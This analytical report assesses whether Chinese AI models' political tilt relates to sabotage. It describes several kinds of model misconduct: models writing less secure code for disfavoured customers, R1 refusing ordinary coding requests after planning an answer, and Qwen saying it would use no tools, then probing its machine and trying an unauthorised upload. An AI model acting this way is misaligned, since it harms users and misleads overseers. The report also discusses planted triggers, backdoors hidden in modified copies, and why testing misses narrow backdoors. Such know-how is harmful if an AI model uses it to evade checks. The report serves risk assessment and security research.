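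The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take the same person to about the 64th. Measured as votes on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have had no effect on that measure.

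Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who received the argument, the effect was small, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

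Unlike both of these chatbots, a tilted model doesn't usually raise a topic unprompted, although CEIAS's tests showed that it can do so with China. It also gives much the same account to everyone, including people who already agree with it, instead of arguing against each user's opinion.

A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment is closer to using a tilted model, because the user raised the subject and the answer favoured one side. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a favourable view or weighed the pros and cons. Compared with the balanced version, the favourable one moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 57th percentile. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 standard deviations.

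| Experiment | Who raised the subject | What the chatbot did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | the researchers | argued openly for a policy | about 13 points out of 100 |
| Velez and colleagues, single conversation | the researchers | argued openly against the user's view | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | usually the chatbot | argued briefly and covertly against the user's view | 0.034 standard deviations |
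| Velez and colleagues, social media | the user, as a paid task | gave a favourable account | 0.168 standard deviations |

Even the social media test is an imperfect guide to answers about China. Most people have their own experience of social media, but a reader who knows little about Tibet may have no basis for doubting an answer, which could make the effect larger. Slogans about an "inalienable part of China" could instead put readers off. Colville and colleagues suggest that some users may accept propaganda when it appears beside facts, while others may reject both. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to read either a Chinese model's actual answers or balanced ones, then asking about their views of China a month later.

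Covert persuasion can also hurt the company behind it, because users whose chatbot argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Chinese companies that want foreign customers would have a similar reason to avoid obvious tilt.

### How many political answers would different products give?

Only a small share of conversations with general chatbots is political. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its model Claude in September 2026, in which 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% on elections or voting. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the war in Iran. Conversations about a foreign country that is not in the news are presumably rarer.

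The number of tilted answers a product gives is N × p × c × t, where N is the total number of answers, p is the share about politics, c is the share of those political answers on subjects where Chinese models tend to tilt, and t is the share of those that the model tilts. Suppose four products each give a million answers, with c at 5% and t at 25%. The value of t is close to the 24% that CEIAS found in English on its ten most affected topics, while c is a guess. For the general chatbot, p is 5.75%, which comes from Anthropic's analysis (treating each conversation as one answer). The other values of p are assumptions.

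| Product | Share about politics (p) | Political answers | On subjects prone to tilt | Tilted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 0.01% | 100 | 5 | about 1 |
| Customer-support bot | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | about 13 |
| General chatbot | 5.75% | 57,500 | 2,875 | about 720 |
| News summariser | 40% | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Programmers might prompt the coding tool's political answers by testing it with a question about Tiananmen Square or asking it to fill a demonstration website with text about Taiwan. Even if the assumed share is ten times too low, only about a dozen in a million of the tool's answers would be tilted. An airline's support bot might get more political questions, such as whether Taiwan counts as a domestic destination from Shanghai.

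The estimate for the news summariser is probably too high, because the model mainly needs to shorten an article it is given. If it tilted 5% of the relevant summaries instead of 25%, the total would fall to 1,000 tilted summaries. But a website can show one summary to many people. If 200 people read each one, readers would see tilted text 200,000 times. Each reader would see only a few sentences, which had little effect in the basic income experiment.

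The social media test allows a rough estimate of the general chatbot's effect on opinion. Suppose the million answers go to 200,000 people, and each of the 720 tilted answers reaches a different person and shifts that person's opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. The average shift across all users would then be 0.168 × 720 / 200,000, or about 0.0006 standard deviations, which is less than a fiftieth of the effect of the covert argument about basic income.

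Even with an average this small, the effect on people who use a product to learn about China can be substantial. If half the questions to a homework assistant for a modern Chinese history course concern subjects prone to tilt, the same model would give 125,000 tilted answers in a million, about 100,000 times as many as in the coding tool. By comparison, the most tilted model in CEIAS's English tests was about five times as tilted as the least. What users ask about is therefore a much better guide to how many tilted answers they will read than which Chinese model the product runs on.

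## Can political training make a model's code less secure?

Political training may make a model's code less secure. Three companies have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when told the code is for a group or government that Beijing dislikes. Political training is a plausible cause, but nobody has ruled out other explanations, and all three companies sell security services or modified models.

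A coding tool gets few political questions, so it gives few politically slanted answers. However, its input, such as the system prompt or the files it works on, may often identify the customer. If political training changes how a model responds to that customer, the effect would appear in the code.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested the published weights of the full R1 model, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

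Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a standing instruction. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Other versions added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the additions was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

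Another AI model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 responses as a check, and the AI judge was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. But the judge might have rated code as less secure when its input showed that the code was for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it withheld that information.

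With the plain instruction, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, so about eight more programs in every 100 would have severe flaws. CrowdStrike describes the increase as "up to 50%", which readers could mistake for 50 percentage points.

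Some of that rise may come from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post article on earlier results from CrowdStrike's tests. The Post article put the rate for industrial control systems in general at 22.8%. If the two sets of results are comparable, the control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4.

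The Tibet figure could also be partly luck. Each version of the instruction produced at most 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each). With samples that small, a gap of 8.2 points would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce three or four such gaps on average even if the added phrases had no effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case, because the company gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Combined results for all the prompts that mention Tibet would be much stronger evidence than the single example, but CrowdStrike has not published them.

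In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web app in a prompt that mentioned Uyghurs and several other sensitive subjects. R1 wrote a working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the app never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. R1's code had severe flaws in every repetition of the test. Its code had milder flaws when the researchers made a similar request for a football fan club's website.

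R1also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 reasoned that helping "might be against policies", chose to focus on the technical problem and wrote a detailed plan, but then answered only that it could not assist. Since CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, these refusals must come from training.

CrowdStrike sells security software, including products for companies that use AI, and advertises it below the study. It therefore benefits when AI-written code looks dangerous, although it does not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage.

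### Side effect, distraction or deliberate trigger?

CrowdStrike favors the explanation that R1's insecure code is an unintended side effect of political training. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may make it behave badly in other ways, including by writing worse code.

CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original result. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect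 disappeared. CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse, that political training leads to insecure code. The original result makes that more plausible but doesn't show it happens.

A side effect can also look like a planted trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code. Their misbehaviour was reduced in standard tests but came back when they were given harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Nobody had chosen those words as a trigger. A link between "Tibet" and worse code is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted a trigger.

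Political training could also cause flaws more directly. If a model has learned both to refuse requests about Falun Gong and to help programmers, a coding request that involves Falun Gong might trigger both behaviors, and the model might respond with careless code instead of refusing or helping fully.

Another possibility is that any unusual detail distracts the model. It may use part of its reasoning to work out what Falun Gong has to do with a payment page, leaving less for whether the page is secure. If so, mentioning the Amish might have the same effect. CrowdStrike's list of phrases can't rule this out, because the only places and groups on it were the United States and seven that are politically charged. It included no obscure but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan.

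The Washington Post article adds that the code in the training data from projects in Tibet may be of lower quality than the code from American projects, and a model could have learned the difference. The article also raises the possibility that the government has ordered DeepSeek to sabotage the help it gives.

| Explanation | Who would get weaker code | Before political fine-tuning | Western models |
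|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of political training | groups that Chinese rules treat as hostile | little or no effect | no effect for the same groups |
| Distraction | anyone described in an unusual way | same effect | similar effect |
| Uneven training data | places with little good code online | same effect | similar effect |
| Deliberate trigger | whomever the saboteur chose | no effect, if added in fine-tuning | no effect |

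The first and last rows lead to similar predictions, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as the kind of flaw. A saboteur would want working code that the customer will install, but one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid code in its programming language. Refusing 45% of Falun Gong's requests would also reduce the chances of getting flawed software onto its computers.

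The largest published effect was for the Islamic State. The Washington Post reported that 42.1% of responses were unsafe when the industrial control system was for the group. This fits the idea that R1 writes worse code for customers it associates with wrongdoing, but a model could learn that association for the Islamic State from almost any country's news. Chinese political training may matter mainly because it teaches the model to associate Falun Gong and Uyghur groups with wrongdoing too.

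CrowdStrike also found a similar pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. This complicates CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, because *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek's distilled models had lost almost all of R1's censorship. The distilled model may have kept R1's negative associations without its refusals. It may instead have learned R1's habit of reasoning at length about irrelevant details, or Llama may already have had the weakness.

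Testing the original Llama with the same phrases would help settle this. CrowdStrike ran its full set of prompts on Western models, including one with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the distilled model. But for the two Western models it discusses, it reports only how secure their code was without the added phrases, so readers can't tell whether mentioning Tibet made their code worse too.

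### Tests of newer models

No academic group appears to have replicated the study, but two companies have run similar tests on newer models. The consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, using CrowdStrike's wording for the standing instruction. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code each model wrote for a neutral user with the code it wrote for a US government agency.

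| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

These are relative changes in a score, so they can't be converted into percentage points of vulnerable programs. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the firm could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If a model refuses some tasks more often for one customer than for another, the remaining code doesn't allow a fair comparison.

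The results don't show a simple link between political training and insecure code. CEIAS found that Kimi K2.5 was the most politically tilted of the four models it tested, yet Kimi's code was no worse for the US government. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. If there were a secret instruction to sabotage Americans, it would have to be missing from some companies' models or have been added between 2025 and 2026.

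Booz Allen acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure work, and it promotes its own ability to test them. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence was too weak to support the report's causal claims, and that real government programmers were unlikely to write such prompts. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers "pretty implausible". He suspected a side effect of political fine-tuning and expected the difference to be small in practice.

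Hirundo, which sells versions of Qwen with less political bias, published the most direct test of a shared cause in October 2026. It ran Qwen3-Coder's weights itself and repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, which stores users' private secrets. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that the app was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was meant for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a group campaigning for democracy in Hong Kong, the risk that one user could see other users' secrets was 28% higher. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if a working attack broke into it, which is more reliable than an AI judge's opinion.

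It then repeated the test after removing the model's political alignment, and the gaps disappeared. Luria says this proves that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the alignment fixes it. If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that political training causes the flaws.

But chance could explain some of it. Hirundo built 190 apps per customer with each model. In a sample of that size, a 19% relative increase could easily be luck if it was from 40% to 47.6%, but an increase from 60% to 71.4% would be harder to attribute to chance. The gaps Luria highlights also come from different measures and comparisons. If Hirundo chose them because they were large, they would probably have shrunk in a second test even if the model hadn't changed.

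The removal may also have changed more than the model's politics, for instance by making it less sensitive to who the customer is. Hirundo could check this by removing an unrelated behaviour in the same way and repeating the test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to alignment with the Chinese government, and tests its effect on answers to sensitive questions. Researchers without a product to sell could suppress that pattern while either model writes code for a Tibetan bank, which would show whether the pattern is connected to the code's security.

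There is less evidence about Western models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 programming puzzles, with and without irrelevant details about the developer, such as nationality, gender and experience. Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles without these details and 66.0% on average with them, while GPT-OSS did slightly better with them. Irrelevant context can therefore change how well a Western model writes code, but the researchers found no systematic pattern in security flaws. Competition puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases, so they offer few chances to make such mistakes, and the details about the developer were not political.

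There seems to be no published test of whether American models write weaker code for groups that are unpopular in the United States. Booz Allen tested Claude, but its prompts covered subjects that are sensitive in China. The Islamic State would not work as a test case, because Western models refuse to help it.

### If the cause is political training

If the training that gives a model its political tilt also makes its code less secure, a buyer who sees a strong tilt has a reason to expect more security flaws for some customers. This would weaken the argument that open influence replaces sabotage, which depends on a model's political answers being separate from the security of its code.

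An attacker who had read CrowdStrike's study would know which organisations' software to examine first, even if nobody intended the flaws. People in political debates can easily overlook the difference between accident and sabotage. For example, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the study highlighted the combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

The number of extra flawed programs depends on how often prompts include something politically sensitive about the customer. Suppose a company uses R1 to write 100,000 programs, and one prompt in a thousand contains a phrase that raises the rate of severe flaws by 8.2 percentage points. The phrase would add about eight flawed programs to the roughly 19,000 that would be vulnerable anyway. If the customer were a Tibetan organisation whose name had the same effect and appeared in all 100,000 prompts, the name would add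 8,200.

Users may not have to type the phrase. Heim points out that coding agents read existing files automatically, and that a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal which company or government agency owns it.

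## Does open influence make hidden sabotage unnecessary?

Open influence doesn't make hidden sabotage unnecessary, because a state cannot use slanted answers to steal documents or shut down a power grid. China may still have good reasons not to sabotage its companies' models. The main one is that many foreigners would stop using the models if anyone found out, and this would be true even if the models had no political tilt.

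### The argument for substitution

The argument has five steps:

1. The Chinese state wants released models to spread its account of events.
2. Visible alignment spreads that account.
3. Chinese law already secures visible alignment, at little extra cost to the state.
4. If anyone discovered sabotage in a Chinese model, foreigners would turn away from Chinese models.
5. Sabotage would therefore add little to what the state already has, and would put it at risk.

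This argument is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published it in full. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) comes close. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none. He calls the documented political shaping of Chinese models "more boring, and more telling". But Kaplan, whose company is building software that monitors AI agents, doesn't conclude that sabotage is unnecessary. He thinks people defending a computer must guard against a malicious model whether or not a government ordered it.

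Others make the different claim that influence matters more than security. Wang (2026), in *The Global Danger of China’s State-Controlled AI Models*, objects that the debate about Kimi K3 focused on economic competition and national security and paid far less attention to what people will read. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that US officials' bigger fear is that heavy use of Chinese models could eventually draw American society towards Beijing's worldview. Influence could matter more than security even if China were also planting backdoors.

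The state probably wants models to spread its account, although most of the tilt seems to be a by-product of rules made for China. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western AI systems could subtly influence their users. People who see that danger in foreign models would presumably welcome the same effect from Chinese ones. The state can benefit from a tilt it didn't plan, so the argument works even if nobody designed the models to persuade foreigners.

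Visible alignment spreads the official account, though it probably has little effect on most users' opinions. It also requires little from the state, since companies already have to train and test their models for the Chinese market.

If sabotage were discovered, China would risk losing more than influence. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese AI firms prioritize adoption and that developers worldwide choose their models for strong performance at little or no cost. Developers who chose a free model for its price can often switch to another. Stanford HAI points out that open models also let users keep control of their data. A backdoor that sent data out would destroy that advantage. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing supports open weights partly because they offset China's shortage of computing power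 and help its chipmakers. Those benefits would also suffer if foreign developers left.

The history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, complicates this step. Booz Allen notes that the United States watched both companies gain a foothold for a decade, and that replacing their equipment has cost billions of dollars and was still unfinished in 2026. American officials acted mainly on the risk of sabotage, without publicly proving that any had happened. A Chinese AI company could also lose its American customers without proof of sabotage, so avoiding sabotage protects its sales less than the argument assumes. Because replacement is slow, a saboteur might also keep some access for years after being caught.

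### What a saboteur would stand to lose

Leaving aside the cost of building the backdoor, sabotage is worthwhile for the state if its value exceeds the expected loss from discovery, or S > d × f × A. Here S is the value of the sabotage to the state, d is the chance that somebody discovers it, A is the value of everything the state gains from foreigners using Chinese models, and f is the share of A that it would lose after a discovery.

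The numbers below are invented. They assume a 20% chance of discovery and a loss of half of A.

| Situation | Value of sabotage (S) | Value of adoption (A) | Expected loss (d × f × A) | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine spying in peacetime | 4 | 100 | 10 | no |
| The same, if the models had no political tilt | 4 | 90 | 9 | no |
| Preparing to disrupt an enemy's power grid | 30 | 100 | 10 | yes |
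| The same, when war is close | 30 | 20 | 2 | yes |

Political influence affects this calculation only as part of A. If it accounts for 10 of the 100 points and commercial and technical benefits account for the other 90, removing all the political tilt lowers the expected loss from 10 to 9. Most of the deterrent is the risk of losing the commercial and technical benefits of adoption, which Chinese companies would face even if their models discussed Tiananmen Square frankly.

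The deterrent also weakens as war approaches, because foreign governments would ban Chinese models anyway. But a state cannot add a backdoor to a copy somebody has already downloaded, so it would have to plant the backdoor in peacetime and risk discovery for years, although a backdoor that does nothing until a crisis is harder to discover.

### Five aims a state might have

Spreading its account of events is only one of the things a state might want from AI models.

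| Aim | Does visible alignment serve it? | What could hidden sabotage add? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of speech at home | yes, directly | almost nothing, since the state can give Chinese companies orders |
| Narratives abroad | partly | propaganda that appears only at a chosen moment, such as an election |
| Commercial dependence | no, and it puts off some customers | nothing, and discovery would reduce dependence |
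| Intelligence collection | no | data from organisations that run the models themselves |
| Disruption of an adversary's systems | barely | flaws or commands that take effect in a crisis |

Within China, visible ideological alignment is one part of a much larger system of state control. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from an Australian think tank, describes AI as turning that system into a precise tool for managing the population. A regulator that can order a company to retrain its chatbot does not need to tamper with the chatbot secretly.

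Commercial dependence comes from price and quality. According to Luria, Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from Qwen, Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the legal AI company Harvey built its new model on Kimi. Such companies would have to spend time and money to switch. If ideological tilt has any effect, it makes companies less likely to depend on these models. For example, Gorlla told Albergotti that financial firms worry about how a censored model would describe risk in the Chinese property sector.

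China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", as Remler quotes it. If a Dutch engineer pastes a confidential design into a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, an intelligence agency could ask the company for the conversation without having to sabotage the model. If the engineer's employer runs the same model on its own servers, the Chinese company never receives the design. For collecting intelligence, sabotage would therefore be most useful against users who downloaded the weights to keep their data private.

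Visible alignment can slightly help disruption if a model refuses to help defend against Chinese hackers. Booz Allen gave models matched pairs of requests to build tools for US government agencies, with one request in each pair concerning China and the other Russia. One pair asked for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, or Cozy Bear, a group linked to Russian intelligence. Booz Allen says the Chinese models always refused the China version and always complied with the Russian one, although the average refusal rates it reports for the China tasks are well below 100%. A defender who gets a refusal can ask another model, so these refusals would give Chinese hackers little protection.

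### Different agencies, different rewards

The main objection to the substitution argument is that influence over opinion cannot replace espionage or disruption. If Qwen persuaded every reader in Poland that Beijing is right about Taiwan, China's intelligence services would still not have the Polish army's plans, and its military would still be unable to stop trains carrying supplies to a war. Successful persuasion might make some conflicts less likely, but a state that expects conflict would still prepare for it.

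These aims also fall to different parts of the state. The CAC regulates what chatbots write, and the Central Propaganda Department oversees the party's messaging. The Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence, and the People's Liberation Army prepares for war. A chatbot that praises policy in Xinjiang doesn't help an intelligence officer whose career depends on stealing documents.

An intelligence agency may also ignore losses that fall on others. In the peacetime example above, a backdoor would leave the state worse off, because the gain is 4 points and the expected loss is 10. Alibaba and the officials responsible for trade would bear most of that loss. If the agency counted only a tenth of the total loss, it would compare a gain of 4 with a loss of 1 and go ahead.

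Remler's account of the Chinese system can support either side. He writes that the party tolerates no independent centres of power, which suggests that its leaders could stop an agency from endangering an important industry, but only if they knew of the operation and understood the commercial risk. He also argues that Chinese companies could not legally or politically refuse a request from the party. The state could therefore probably make a company cooperate, but this isn't evidence that it has ever ordered one to plant a backdoor.

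### Volt Typhoon

The best-known evidence that China prepares for disruption is an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI published with several allied governments in February 2024. It said the hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because the choice of targets did not look like ordinary spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denies involvement.

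If the American account is correct, the Chinese state wants something that favourable text cannot provide, and it accepted the risk of being caught even though China had a great deal of trade with the United States to lose.

However, Volt Typhoon did not need an AI model. Its hackers typically got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls, obtained administrators' passwords, and used tools already installed on the network to look like ordinary staff. The intrusions are evidence of China's aims, but not of any interest in sabotaging models.

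These other routes are also less likely than a sabotaged model to implicate a Chinese company if discovered. The group hid its traffic through hijacked routers made mostly by two American companies, Cisco and Netgear, so exposing the operation did not incriminate a Chinese manufacturer. A backdoor in Qwen's original weights would directly implicate Alibaba, so a planner with both options would usually choose the routers.

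This is a good reason to think sabotage of models is less likely than the aims alone would suggest. But it is ordinary hacking that makes such sabotage less necessary, and open influence has no bearing on it. If American utilities secured their routers and also gave AI agents access to their control software, sabotaging the model would become more attractive than ordinary hacking, however much or little the model slanted its answers about Taiwan.

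### Could influence and sabotage help each other?

Remler thinks wide adoption of Chinese models gives the party leverage, spreads its ideology and security weaknesses into foreign systems, and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, influence and sabotage are complements rather than substitutes, because wide adoption makes both more valuable.

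Wide use would help both open influence and hidden sabotage. A model that 10,000 organisations run can give slanted answers in all of them, and a backdoor in it could reach all of them. But most organisations are of little interest to a spy. If the first thousand users include a defence contractor and two electricity companies, and the next 9,000 are online shops, the later users add a lot to the model's commercial value but little to its value for sabotage. They also bring more people who might notice something odd. Beyond some point, growth adds more to what the state could lose than to what a saboteur could gain.

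Visible political tilt also complements sabotage less well than wide adoption does. A defence ministry that sees a model recite Beijing's position on Taiwan may refuse to install it, and a backdoor is useless if the ministry never runs the model. Someone planning sabotage would therefore want the model to seem politically neutral, at least in English. Chinese law makes that difficult for a company that publishes the same model at home and abroad.

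A saboteur could avoid this problem by publishing an altered copy. Anyone can download Qwen, remove its political training, add a backdoor and post the result under an unfamiliar name as an "uncensored" version. If someone found the backdoor, Alibaba could truthfully say that it came from elsewhere. This would risk China's reputation much less than sabotaging the original, although fewer important organisations would install a model from an unknown account.

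Political training could also cause both influence and security harm without deliberate sabotage. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote weaker code for some groups, possibly because of that training.

### Has anyone found a backdoor?

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer or the state planted a backdoor in a major Chinese model. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that no solid evidence had confirmed officials' fears of backdoors that steal data. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises an August report in the online magazine Rest of World that reached the same conclusion. Booz Allen, which wants Chinese models banned from government work, did not see the models insert backdoors into the code they wrote. This finding is narrower, because a model can carry a hidden trigger without inserting backdoors into the code it writes.

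Some companies use the word "backdoor" more loosely. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors". Weaker code for certain customers fits a broad definition of a backdoor, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it.

The most suspicious incident so far became public on 26 October 2026. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test. The model had been on Hugging Face since August and had more than three million downloads, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

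Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents typical security analysis tasks. One task was to write a rule for detecting a certain kind of malicious download. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection, but Cohere said it could have succeeded on a developer's laptop.

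AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) adds that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. At that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, so it benefits from doubts about Alibaba. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

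An accident of training is the likelier explanation. Companies teach agents by rewarding them for completing tasks in thousands of simulated computer environments. If many of Alibaba's environments saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do that by default. Сизов (2026) writes in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that researchers quickly favoured this kind of explanation over espionage. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company's models had also picked up strange habits in training.

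For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point then tested whether the model would consistently produce the same address. It gave the model the recorded command up to the point where the address should appear, and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different addresses, some of which were invalid or looked local, so no single address can have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the total. A spy would need the model to send stolen files to the right place much more often than that. The original upload would also have been ineffective as theft, since it contained only a test string and went to a server easily linked to Alibaba.

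Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, notes that the replays began after the model had already started a command, so they cannot show how often it would attempt an upload when given a fresh task. Critics similarly thought that Cohere's own follow-up tests steered the model towards the behaviour. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe attempt but not a proven backdoor. A company loses control of files uploaded to a stranger's server even if nobody planned the upload, and Wes advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until somebody has investigated further.

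### How much the absence of a finding shows

The lack of a documented backdoor is strong evidence that none exists only if the search was likely to find one. If an analyst initially puts the chance of a planted backdoor at 5% and testers then find nothing, how far the analyst should lower that estimate depends on how likely the tests were to detect a backdoor if it existed.

| Chance that testers would find an existing backdoor | Estimate after they find nothing |
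|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

Someone would probably detect a crude backdoor. Millions of people have downloaded these models, many security companies are studying them, and the first to prove deliberate sabotage would become famous. A model that regularly sent customers' files to one address would soon be detected. In the Qwen incident, Cohere noticed even a very rare action that had no apparent connection to the model's task.

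Testing may have close to zero chance of finding a narrow backdoor, such as one triggered by the name of a particular electricity company. Even a fault with no trigger can be hard to catch. If it happens once in every 100,000 actions, a tester would need to check about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Better tools could narrow this gap, but they are at an early stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented its findings as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models. Remler thinks the US government has not made adversarial testing of Chinese models a priority, and wants the Department of Energy to start a classified programme. If a government found a backdoor, it might keep the discovery secret to avoid warning whoever planted it, so the public record may be incomplete.

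The lack of discovered backdoors also doesn't favour substitution over other explanations. Nobody would find backdoors if open influence had made sabotage unnecessary, but also if the state feared losing foreign customers, if hacking routers were easier, if no agency had yet worked out how to sabotage a model reliably, or if the backdoors were well hidden.

### How much of the argument survives

The weak form of the claim, that visible influence is more likely than sabotage in a given Chinese model, is almost certainly true. Researchers have measured political refusals or tilt in many Chinese models, and the law requires companies to train models to give acceptable answers. No known law requires companies to add backdoors, and nobody has proved that any company has. But the weak form would still be true even if one Chinese model in ten had a backdoor.

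Open influence does not make hidden sabotage unnecessary for intelligence collection or disruption, the two aims that sabotage would serve best. The argument is more plausible for propaganda. A state that can have its account of Taiwan openly trained into a model gains little by hiding the same account behind a trigger, except when timing or secrecy matters, as in an election.

A more defensible claim is that Chinese companies and the officials who promote them have a lot to lose if sabotage is discovered, and that China's hackers have other ways into foreign networks. These are reasons to think sabotage of a leading developer's original weights is unlikely in peacetime. The argument is strongest for a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad under its own name, and hardly applies to an anonymous account offering a modified copy of Alibaba's model.

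## What should a risk assessment conclude from censorship scores?

A high censorship score is a good reason to distrust a model's answers on certain subjects and in certain languages. It gives almost no reason to suspect sabotage, and a low score does not justify ruling sabotage out.

### Why a high score barely changes the chance of sabotage

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence arrives. If S means that somebody has sabotaged a model and T means that the model shows political tilt, the rule is:

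P(S | T) = P(T | S) × P(S) / [P(T | S) × P(S) + P(T | not S) × P(not S)]

P(S) is the analyst's estimate, before testing, of the chance that the model is sabotaged. P(T | S) is the chance that a sabotaged model would show tilt, and P(T | not S) is the chance that a clean one would.

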